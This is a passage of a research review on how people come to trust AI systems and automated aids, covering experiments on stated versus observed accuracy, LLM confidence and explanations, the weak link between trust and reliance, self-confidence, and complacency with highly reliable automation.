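The same research included a field experiment with a chatbot that answered parents' questions. Raphaël Raux, one of the researchers, described the result in MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025). Some of the chatbot's useless answers came from misunderstandings that a person might have had, and others from ones that seemed unreasonable. Although both kinds of answer were equally useless, the unreasonable ones damaged trust much more and made people less likely to ask another question.

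A larger experiment found a weaker effect on what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

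Participants bid less after more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. Their average bid fell by only 6 cents between one error and five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have lowered their bid by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants' bids may have fallen less partly because success also depended on how well they wrote their own instructions.

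Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's expectations of AI more. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors unusually easy to see, so participants may have worked out what the tool was good at. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams led to lower bids than five on hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and it needs a proper test.

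Losing trust in an aid after an easy error can lead to worse decisions, even when the loss of trust is reasonable. Imagine two aids that are each right 90% of the time. One makes all its errors on cases where its user can spot them, and the other makes them on cases that its user can't judge. A user who corrects the first aid's obvious mistakes and otherwise follows it will be right every time, while a user who follows the second will be right only 90% of the time. The first aid is more useful, but its user sees all its errors and may stop following it on the hard cases, where it is always right. In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's first study, the aid that missed only easy targets lost people's trust in much this way.

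## Does believed performance count as much as actual performance?

Users often don't find out about a system's errors, so they can't learn from them. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether the answer was right. Such users still form beliefs about how well the system performs, based on whatever information they have, such as its advertised accuracy, whether it agrees with them, how sure it sounds and what other people say about it.

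Questionnaires show a strong link between how well people think a system performs and how much they trust it. But to show that the belief causes the trust, an experimenter has to change what people believe about the system while the system stays the same.

The other claim is that improving a system's actual performance raises trust in it. To test this, an experimenter has to change the system, let users find out about the change as they normally would, and then measure their trust. If the experimenter announces the improvement, the experiment partly tests the first claim again.

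The evidence for the first claim is good. The second seems to hold mainly when users can see that the system is better.

### Stated and observed accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied what people read about a model separately from what they saw it do. Participants recruited online read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their own.

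In the first experiment, 1,994 people each judged 40 cases. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier speed daters. The statements were true. Yin and colleagues had built four models with those accuracies and chosen cases on which all four made the same predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

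A later experiment with 1,042 people varied both the model's stated accuracy (50% or 90%) and its actual accuracy on the first 20 cases (55%, 80% or 100%). Everyone saw the same predictions for the last 20 cases, so any difference in trust at that point came from what people had read or seen earlier.

The table shows how much of the variation between participants each kind of accuracy explained. Yin and colleagues didn't report effect sizes for observed accuracy, so the last column is calculated from their significance tests, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

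| Measure of trust | Stated accuracy, before feedback | Stated accuracy, after feedback | Observed accuracy, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% | 1–2% |
| Switches to the model's answer after disagreeing | 6.1% | 1.4% | 7–8% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% | 5–11% |

Before feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Stated accuracy had a medium effect on switching to the model's prediction, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.25. This supports the first claim, since the model's predictions were identical in every group.

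After feedback, the effect of the stated figure shrank by about four-fifths on this measure, and the model's score mattered more. That is a surprisingly large change for 20 cases. A model that was right for 450 of 500 earlier speed daters and then for 16 of 20 new ones has been right 89.6% of the time, so the new cases should hardly change anyone's opinion of it. Participants may have given too much weight to a small sample. They may also have reasonably suspected that a figure from old data wouldn't hold for new cases.

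### When the two conflict

Participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more after seeing it score only 80%. This is probably because the screen also showed them their own scores, and only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model.

Further evidence comes from people who had read that the model was 60% accurate and then scored between 60% and 80% themselves. Their scores were better than the stated figure, but the screen showed that they had done worse than the model. Afterwards, they switched to its answers more often, by 15 percentage points if they were paid a flat fee and 11 if they earned a bonus for correct answers.

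A larger gap between stated and observed accuracy had a different effect. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases. After a score of 100%, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, there was no significant difference between the two groups. Discarding the 90% claim was reasonable at that point, because a model with 90% accuracy would get 11 or fewer cases right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20.

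The people who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it score 55% also didn't trust it significantly more afterwards, even if they had scored below 55% themselves. Seeing a model fall short of its stated accuracy may therefore cancel the effect of learning that it is better than oneself. But in the later experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still mattered after people saw the model score 55%, so they seem to give a discredited figure less weight without ignoring it completely.

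These experiments support the second claim less strongly than the term "observed accuracy" suggests. Participants never learned whether any single prediction was right. They saw the model's score as a percentage on a screen, which is another statement about performance, although a more convincing one. If the model had improved without participants seeing a score, it might have gained much less trust.

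Even a low accuracy figure can raise trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted its predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy, even though 50% is no better than guessing. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the percentage as a frequency. Some people may take any precise figure as a sign that someone has tested the system.

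### Days of work with a wrongly described system

Yin and colleagues' participants judged only 40 cases. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) studied what happens to a false first impression over two days in one experiment and four in the other. Their participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was 75% reliable. They were told beforehand that it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable.

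At first, people expected the aid to perform as the introduction had suggested. After the first day, those who had expected 90% gave estimates no different from the true figure, but those who had expected 60% underestimated the aid until the end of both experiments. Understating a system's performance may therefore damage its reputation for longer than overstating it.

The model that treats trust as a tally of successes and failures can produce this pattern. If a failure counts 1.5 times as much as a success, belief in a 75% reliable aid settles at 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 1.5), or 67%. Someone who starts at 90% passes 75% on the way down, while someone who starts at 60% rises toward 67% and never reaches 75%. With enough time, though, the first person would also end up below 75%, which Barg-Walkow and Rogers didn't find in four days.

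The false descriptions made little difference to how people used the aid. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that the stated figure affected behaviour even after feedback. People who work with an aid for days have far more experience of it, and those with two tasks may use an aid they think is mediocre because they need the help. In another experiment, people led to expect more from a decision aid were more likely to follow its recommendations, including the poor ones. Expectations can therefore influence behaviour, but perhaps only temporarily.

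### Agreement as a test of accuracy

Without feedback, users can still judge a system by whether it agrees with them, but how well this works depends on how much they know. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the user's errors are unrelated to the system's.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a 70% accurate system | Agreement with a 90% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
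| 60% | 54% | 58% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% |

An expert would probably notice the difference between the two systems after a few dozen cases. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the better system would give less than one extra matching answer in 20 cases, and a user who is guessing would see no difference. The least accurate users, who most need a good system, are therefore the least able to recognise one.

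Experts can also be misled if they treat a system's agreement with them as proof that it performs well. Yu cites research by Selten and colleagues (2023) in which street-level bureaucrats trusted an AI system's recommendations if these confirmed their professional judgement. Users who judge a system this way would trust one that only repeated what they already thought, even though it would be of no use to them.

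Agreement is most misleading as a sign of a system's accuracy when the right answer is counterintuitive. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI assistant called Theta. They were right 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. Yet they tended to be less confident, ask more follow-up questions and take longer when Theta was right. The researchers suggest that people's intuitive answers to these questions were wrong, so Theta's correct answers seemed suspicious.

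### Sounding right

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually explain their answers in fluent prose, which gives users another cue. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from an explanation how likely an answer is to be right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than the best models of 2026.

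A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers call this the model's confidence, and users don't normally see it. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions and short trivia questions, then had the model explain its answers. Participants read each question and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

The researchers scored both sets of estimates by how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

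| Model | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal figures contained useful information that their explanations mostly did not convey. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the answers.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This result is less general than it sounds, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right. Someone with reasonable expectations based on easier, everyday questions would have seemed overconfident in this experiment. The selection of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

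In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People gave much lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it began with "I am sure". They also found longer explanations more convincing. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Length didn't help people judge the answers. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest.

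Matching the wording to the model's confidence made people's estimates more accurate, but it didn't help them choose better answers. Most participants knew too little about the topics to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly why the explanations sound too sure. Developers train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. If so, training could raise perceived performance without improving accuracy.

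Experiments suggest that wrong answers still mislead people. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's responses contained errors, and they did much better when the response was correct. They also did better with medium-length responses than with short ones, but long responses gave no comparable benefit. Some explanation may help people check an answer, even though more text also makes the answer more persuasive.

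A model's confidence isn't always a good guide to whether its answer is right, either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers hardly differed between right and wrong ones. The models were also more confident in an answer when it came from them than when it came from the user. This conflicts with the scores of about 0.75 Steyvers and colleagues found, perhaps because the two teams tested different models or obtained confidence figures differently. If a model's confidence figure is poor, reporting it accurately would still mislead users.

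### Reputation, labels and warnings

People also judge a system by where it comes from. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models that predict whether offenders will commit another crime. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. The first two are only indirect signs of performance.

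Authorship labels can matter more when the content is poor. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label, but fallacious ones got higher ratings when they were credited to a human, or to a human working with AI, than when they were credited to an AI or had no label. So people don't automatically assume that anything an AI writes is competent.

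Citations are another cue that can mislead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot a language model's incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the sources do little to support the answer.

Warnings can lower trust in a system even when the system itself hasn't changed. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that people trusted language models less for health information after reading about the risks. But the warnings did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the models. A warning could therefore make people more sceptical of a product in general but leave them just as sure of their judgement about a particular answer.

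### When better performance raises trust

An experiment in Yu's thesis tests the second claim more directly. An AI career advisor gave 315 students a questionnaire about their interests, showed them the results and recommended jobs. For some students, the software secretly swapped their two strongest interests with their two weakest, so it might recommend automotive engineering to a sociable student with no interest in machines. Some students also read an explanation of how the AI had chosen the jobs.

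Nobody told the students how accurate the advisor was, but they could compare its results with what they knew about themselves. Students with genuine results rated its accuracy at 4.77 out of 7, and those with swapped results at 3.66. The difference is large (d of about 0.8), but 3.66 is only just below the middle of the scale, which is high for results that were close to the opposite of the truth.

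The effect was smaller for ratings of the advisor's ability, which were 0.57 points higher with genuine results (d of about 0.5). Yu estimates that this increase in perceived ability raised trust by about 0.41 points. That estimate is less certain than the one for ability, because students rated ability and trust in the same questionnaire. Still, the results show that a big change in actual performance can produce a modest change in trust, even when people are well placed to judge performance.

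The explanation had no significant effect on perceived ability. Students may not have noticed it among everything else they read. Those who received it rated the AI's openness about its workings at 4.77, compared with 4.50 for those who didn't, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a more noticeable explanation would work.

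Other experiments also found that actual performance can affect trust, at least when the differences are large or easy to see. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were about 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, though few real products differ that much. Every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher on trust than every version of a less accurate one, and accuracy affected trust more than how faithfully the explanations described how the classifier worked. Yin and colleagues also describe experiments with a simulated factory line, where users got feedback as they worked and their trust settled at a level that matched the system's accuracy.

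Users may notice that a system has improved without trusting it more. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), about 150 people watched an image-detection system get better, get worse or stay the same. The change in accuracy had no detectable effect on trust. But among people who had corrected the system's mistakes, those who saw it improve were more likely to believe it was updating correctly than those who saw no change. Having to make corrections lowered trust, perhaps because it drew attention to the mistakes.

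Small improvements to an already good system are hard to notice, even with perfect feedback. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 99%, and each user checks 20 answers. About 36% of the first system's users would see no errors, compared with 82% of the second's. The second system makes a fifth as many errors, but many users of either system would see 20 correct answers.

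## Does more trust mean that people follow the advice?

The usual explanation of why people use good systems is that good performance makes people trust a system, and trust makes them rely on it. If this is right, people who trust a system more should follow its advice more, and a person should follow it more when their trust rises. An improvement that changes people's behaviour should also do so by changing their trust. Researchers have tested all three predictions, with quite different results.

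### Comparing one person with another

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so someone who trusts automation more doesn't necessarily use it more.

The doctoral thesis *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance from ten papers. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Other chapters give the average as 0.13 or 0.11, but the listed figures average 0.15. The highest correlation comes from six people in one of Muir and Moray's milk-plant experiments and could easily be due to chance. In the largest study, with 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 for a system that did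 less of the work and 0.09 for one that did more.

Newer studies also have mixed results. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US military aviators who did four simulated flight tasks at once and could hand them over to automation. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it, though the experiment could have missed a moderate link with so few people. By contrast, Drzakowski gave 253 students a simulated airport security task and found that those who trusted an automatic baggage screener more also used it more.

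*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's trust in an AI fact-checker and how often they followed its advice. But it also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation. Both results can be correct if the groups that trusted the AI more also followed it more, but a mistake in the signs seems possible, so the 0.43 is weak evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but calls the rating "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

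Trust can affect reliance even when the correlation across people is low, because people use rating scales differently. For example, after an aid improves, one operator's trust might rise from 40 to 60 out of 100 and another's from 70 to 90, while both go from following the aid 50% of the time to 70%. Each operator's reliance rose with their trust. But a researcher who compared the two operators only before or only after the improvement would find no link, because their trust differs by 30 points and their reliance is the same.

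Trust ratings are also less specific than behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. A doctor who generally trusts a diagnostic program may still have good reason to reject its answer for one patient.

### Making the system more reliable

When experimenters make a system more reliable, trust and reliance usually both rise. Patton found this consistently in the papers that varied reliability and measured both trust and reliance. But according to Patton and Wickens, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance when reliability increased. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites three experiments for this comparison, so the ratio may well differ for other tasks.

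In Short's two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. They had an automated forecast that was either 70% or 90% reliable. The more reliable forecast raised trust, reliance and the accuracy of their decisions, but people tended to rely on it less than they should have.

Reliance may also fall less than trust after errors. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) describe this pattern in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies. The behavioural evidence comes mainly from one experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people kept relying too much on an AI system after it made errors.

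These results suggest that reliability doesn't affect reliance only through trust. Suppose a more reliable aid raises trust by 0.8 standard deviations and reliance by 0.4. If the whole effect came through trust, reliance would have to rise by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust. But people who differ by one standard deviation in trust differ by only about 0.15 standard deviations in reliance, on average. At that rate, trust would account for 0.12 of the 0.4, or less than a third.

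The rest could come from people who notice that the aid is right more often and follow it without feeling differently about it. Or a change in one person's trust may affect their behaviour more than the differences in trust between people suggest. Yu's finding that performance correlates less closely with behaviour than with attitudes fits either explanation.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

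Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that trust alone can't determine reliance, because a person who doesn't use the machine has to do the job some other way, usually by hand. In their account, people use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and work by hand when the reverse is true.

A novice and a veteran who run the same plant might trust its automatic controller equally, but the veteran might be much more confident in her ability to control the plant herself.

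| | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, original controller | 70 | 50 | +20 | Automatic |
| Veteran, original controller | 70 | 85 | −15 | By hand |
| Novice, improved controller | 80 | 50 | +30 | Automatic |
| Veteran, improved controller | 80 | 85 | −5 | By hand |

The improvement raises each operator's trust by 10 points but doesn't change how either of them behaves. If another improvement raised the veteran's trust to 90, she might suddenly hand over the whole job.

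The same comparison has an exact form in the experiments that measure weight on advice, which psychologists call judge–adviser experiments. If the person's errors and the adviser's are unrelated, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate final estimate gives the advice this weight:

best weight on advice = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

"Error" here means the typical size of a person's or adviser's mistakes. If an adviser is typically off by 10, someone who is typically off by 20 should give the advice a weight of 0.80, and someone who is typically off by 5 should give it 0.20. Both may trust the adviser equally and know exactly how accurate it is. A low weight on advice can therefore reflect self-confidence, whether justified or not.

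John Lee's thesis, which contains the experiments behind the account, reports very strong evidence for it. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers in the milk plant. The model also worked with different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

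Those percentages aren't comparable with the 2% from studies that compare different people. Lee's model describes operators over time, includes a personal bias for each, and is of a type that also uses past behaviour to predict present behaviour. Past behaviour is often an excellent predictor because people tend to keep doing what they were doing. The correlations Patton lists from Lee and Moray's 1992 research, which compare 18 operators with one another, are slightly negative (−0.17 to −0.23).

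Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this inertia into a mathematical model. Trust moves part of the way towards the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and self-confidence moves in the same way towards the operator's belief about their own ability. Leaving out random variation, the equation for trust is:

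new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current belief

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast trust changes. The operator switches to automatic control only when their preference for it passes a threshold, and switches back only when their preference for manual control passes an equal threshold.

In a simplified case, preference is just trust minus self-confidence, the threshold is 10 points and s is 0.2. An operator is using automatic control, with trust at 80 and self-confidence at 70. A fault then lowers his belief in the automation from 80 to 40. His trust falls to 72, 66, 60 and 56 over the next four steps, and he takes over only at the fourth, when his trust is 14 points below his self-confidence. A researcher who measured him after three steps would find that his trust had dropped by 20 points but his reliance hadn't changed. This delay could be one reason reliance often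 falls less than trust after an error.

Behaviour also affects trust in this model. Operators can watch some automation even when they aren't using it, as air traffic controllers can with a radar display. With other automation, such as the automatic sorter on a photocopier, they can see how well it works only when it is running. An operator who stops using a machine like that gets no new evidence about it, and in the model their belief drifts back to what it was at the start. So even a real link between trust and reliance may exist partly because using a system changes how much people trust it.

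### Patton's three experiments

Riley (1995) and De Vries and colleagues (2003) also found that people used automation more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. Patton considered the evidence thin because some of the studies were small or changed several things at once. Patton therefore ran three new experiments.

In the first study, 155 students watched a truck fill with packages and had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. At the same time, they matched letter codes on the other half of the screen. An automatic alert signaled when to dispatch the truck and was right in 13 of 15 trials. After trying the task with and without the alert, they chose whether to have it for the next block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy letter codes and once with hard ones.

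Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once trusted it about as much as those who chose it twice. Self-confidence was more closely related to use. It was highest among students who never chose the alert and lowest among those who chose it twice. Hard letter codes reduced correct dispatches from 63% to 57%, but had no significant effect on self-confidence or on the choice of the alert. The students seem to have acted on their own sense of how well they were doing, which didn't quite match their actual performance.

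In the second experiment, 50 people steered a ship and tried to work out which of 5 to 20 other ships was hunting or shadowing them. An aid that highlighted suspicious ships raised their accuracy from 26% to 43%. When they could choose whether to turn it on, their use of it had a correlation of 0.25 with trust. Subtracting self-confidence from trust barely changed the correlation (0.27), and neither correlation was statistically significant. People's accuracy without the aid was unrelated to how often they used it.

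The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 other ships. The table shows the correlations with use of the aid.

| Number of other ships | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| 15 | 0.16 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 28 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.28 |
| All | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.32 |

Overall, trust explained about 1% of the variation in use of the aid, self-confidence explained 8%, and the difference between the two explained 10%. People used the aid more when there were more ships: 45% of the time with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. When Patton controlled for the number of ships, self-confidence still predicted use but trust did not.

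These results support the direction of the effect in Lee and Moray's account but suggest that it is much weaker than in their model. They also don't show whether trust and self-confidence influenced the choice to use the aid or the choice influenced them, because Patton measured both after people had chosen. In the first experiment, this was to keep the questions from influencing the choice. But people who have just managed without help may feel more capable as a result.

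Self-confidence may also matter less when the system is always on. Patton cites an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) in which participants couldn't turn the aid off and only decided whether to act on its advice. Their reliance was related to their trust in the aid but not to their self-confidence. People who trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves still didn't do everything by hand.

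### When the link is stronger or weaker

According to Patton's summary of Hoff and Bashir's view, the link between trust and reliance is weaker when users can't judge how much the system is helping them and when they have little freedom to decide. For example, warehouse workers whose employer requires them to follow a routing program will follow it whatever they think of it. A researcher should expect no correlation between trust and reliance among these workers, even if they would behave very differently given the choice.

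Hoff and Bashir also list factors that can change reliance without changing trust, including the effort it takes to engage the system, the available alternatives, time pressure, and the user's physical condition and awareness of the situation. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) gives an example from interviews with students, who expressed low trust in AI, citing made-up answers, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts' answers more but relied on them less, because social barriers kept them from asking. Making AI less accurate might lower these students' trust further without leading them to ask a human instead.

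Complexity can strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance, depending on what is complex. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the automation fully. Someone who can't follow how a program reached its answer has little besides trust to help them decide whether to rely on it. But a complex task may leave people too busy to act on their distrust. Short cites research by Ku and colleagues (2025) in which trust predicted reliance better when workload was low than when it was high.

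The military aviators also followed more of the automation's prompts when their workload was higher, although their trust didn't predict what they did. But in Patton's third experiment, trust was most closely related to use when the task was hardest, with 28 ships. Patton's earlier review of three workload studies found no consistent pattern. The aviators had four tasks competing for their attention, while Patton's participants had one. Perhaps workload weakens the link between trust and use mainly when people don't have time to manage without the system.

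### Following people from one decision to the next

Measuring trust just before each decision is a better test than using a single rating. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) did this in a judge–adviser task where participants chose between answers instead of giving a number. In each of 30 rounds, participants answered a question, saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and how confident it was, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. This let the researchers compare each rating with what the participant did next.

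Some participants were doctors, who diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On their own they were right 74% of the time, and the AI was right 71%. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These differences are large and much clearer than the correlations across people would suggest. Srinivasan and Thomason also cite earlier research in which people's general tendency to trust didn't predict their reliance on AI, so what someone currently thinks of a particular system may predict it better.

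However, these comparisons combine ratings from different doctors, so they don't isolate changes within one person. Some of the accepted misdiagnoses may have come from doctors who trusted the AI and followed it throughout. Self-confidence could also explain part of the effect. A doctor who learns that she was wrong and the AI was right has reason to trust it more and herself less, and either change would make her more likely to accept its next recommendation.

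### Does trust carry the effect of performance?

Researchers vary a system's performance and use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on behaviour comes from changes in trust. The estimate combines the effect of performance on trust with the relationship between trust and behaviour among people who experienced the same performance.

Suppose that raising an alarm's reliability from 60% to 90% raises trust by 20 points and compliance by 15 percentage points. Suppose also that, at a given reliability, each extra point of trust is associated with 0.25 percentage points more compliance. The increase in trust then accounts for 20 × 0.25, or 5, of the 15 percentage points, and the other 10 come from effects of reliability that don't involve trust.

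In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people did a simulated flying task while responding to a warning system that was sometimes 90% and sometimes 60% reliable. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. False alarms affected whether people complied with warnings, partly through trust. Misses affected whether people relied on the system's silence, but the evidence favoured the conclusion that trust played no part in that effect.

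Chancey and Handley had proposed that trust matters only when people face an obvious choice and some risk. An alarm presents an obvious choice between responding and ignoring it, but when there is no alarm, people can easily fail to notice that they have a choice. Risk seemed to matter too. When they scored the different bases of trust separately, some of them mediated effects on behaviour, but only in the high-risk group. This makes sense if trust is an attitude towards something that could harm you.

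Patton lists two more studies that found that trust was a mediator. But Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, concluded from an earlier experiment that other variables might predict people's responses better than trust does, and warned against assuming that trust is the main link.

Even if people who trust a system more also follow its advice more, trust may not be the cause, because the experimenter controls the system's performance but not people's trust. Two people who saw the same alarms may differ in how accurate they think the system is. The one who thinks it is more accurate will probably both trust it more and comply more, even if the feeling of trust has no effect of its own. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) reports a result that hints at this. General trust in AI predicted how much people intended to rely on financial advice from AI (a standardised effect of 0.23),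 but the effect shrank to 0.05 after the analysis accounted for their opinion of the advice itself. The study measured stated intentions, which people may not act on.

Researchers can also try to change trust without changing the system's competence. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm an AI was and how far it tailored its replies to each person. Participants made a decision, discussed it with the AI and decided again. In every group, between 38% and 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after the conversation. Trust in the AI's competence modestly predicted reliance (a standardised effect of 0.21), but the other kinds of trust did not. There was no evidence that warmth or tailoring changed people's decisions by changing their trust.

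## What happens when a system is almost always right?

A highly reliable system gives its users little reason to check it. Suppose a nurse takes 50 doses a day from a dispensing machine that picks the wrong drug one time in 1,000. On average, the machine will make an error once every 20 working days. Her checks between errors find nothing wrong and take time away from her patients, so she gradually checks less. When the machine does pick the wrong drug, she is less likely to notice than she was in her first week.

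Researchers use the term complacency for checking an automated system too little to notice when it fails. A related problem, automation bias, produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation from the system.

### Watching for rare failures

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, and switched between low and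 high every ten minutes for the others.

After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those using automation whose reliability changed. But when monitoring the automation was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed, so they could evidently recognise a failure when they were paying attention.

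This experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, although people often cite it as evidence that high reliability causes complacency. A system that fails often but predictably may also lead people to stop watching closely. Similarly, operators in the milk plant experiments came to trust a pump with a constant error but not one whose error kept changing. High reliability does seem to increase complacency, however. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency in the 1993 experiment was greatest when reliability was both high and constant. The same paper describes work by May and colleagues, also from 1993, in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they monitored without automation.

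Experimenters usually make systems fail far more often than real ones do, because they need enough failures to analyze. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied more realistic levels of reliability. In each of two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo varied the system's reliability and how mentally demanding the displays were to monitor. They also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the article, places this test in the second study.

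Participants were much worse at monitoring systems that were as reliable as those in real use. In both studies, they trusted the more reliable system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring of highly reliable systems also got worse with experience. They monitored demanding displays less well too, and kept getting worse at it with experience. Practice normally makes people better at a difficult task, but here participants may mostly have learned that failures were rare. Boredom could also explain some of the decline.

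Reliability could have affected trust and monitoring separately, so the fact that they moved in opposite directions doesn't prove that trust caused the poor monitoring. Bailey also found that operators who reported more trust, more confidence in automation and more frequent use of it monitored worse overall. That makes a direct link more likely, although these operators may have differed in other ways too. Experiments with very rare failures also inevitably provide little data per participant. If 15 of 20 people in one group and 11 of 20 in another caught a single failure, the difference could easily be due to chance.

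### Where people's attention goes

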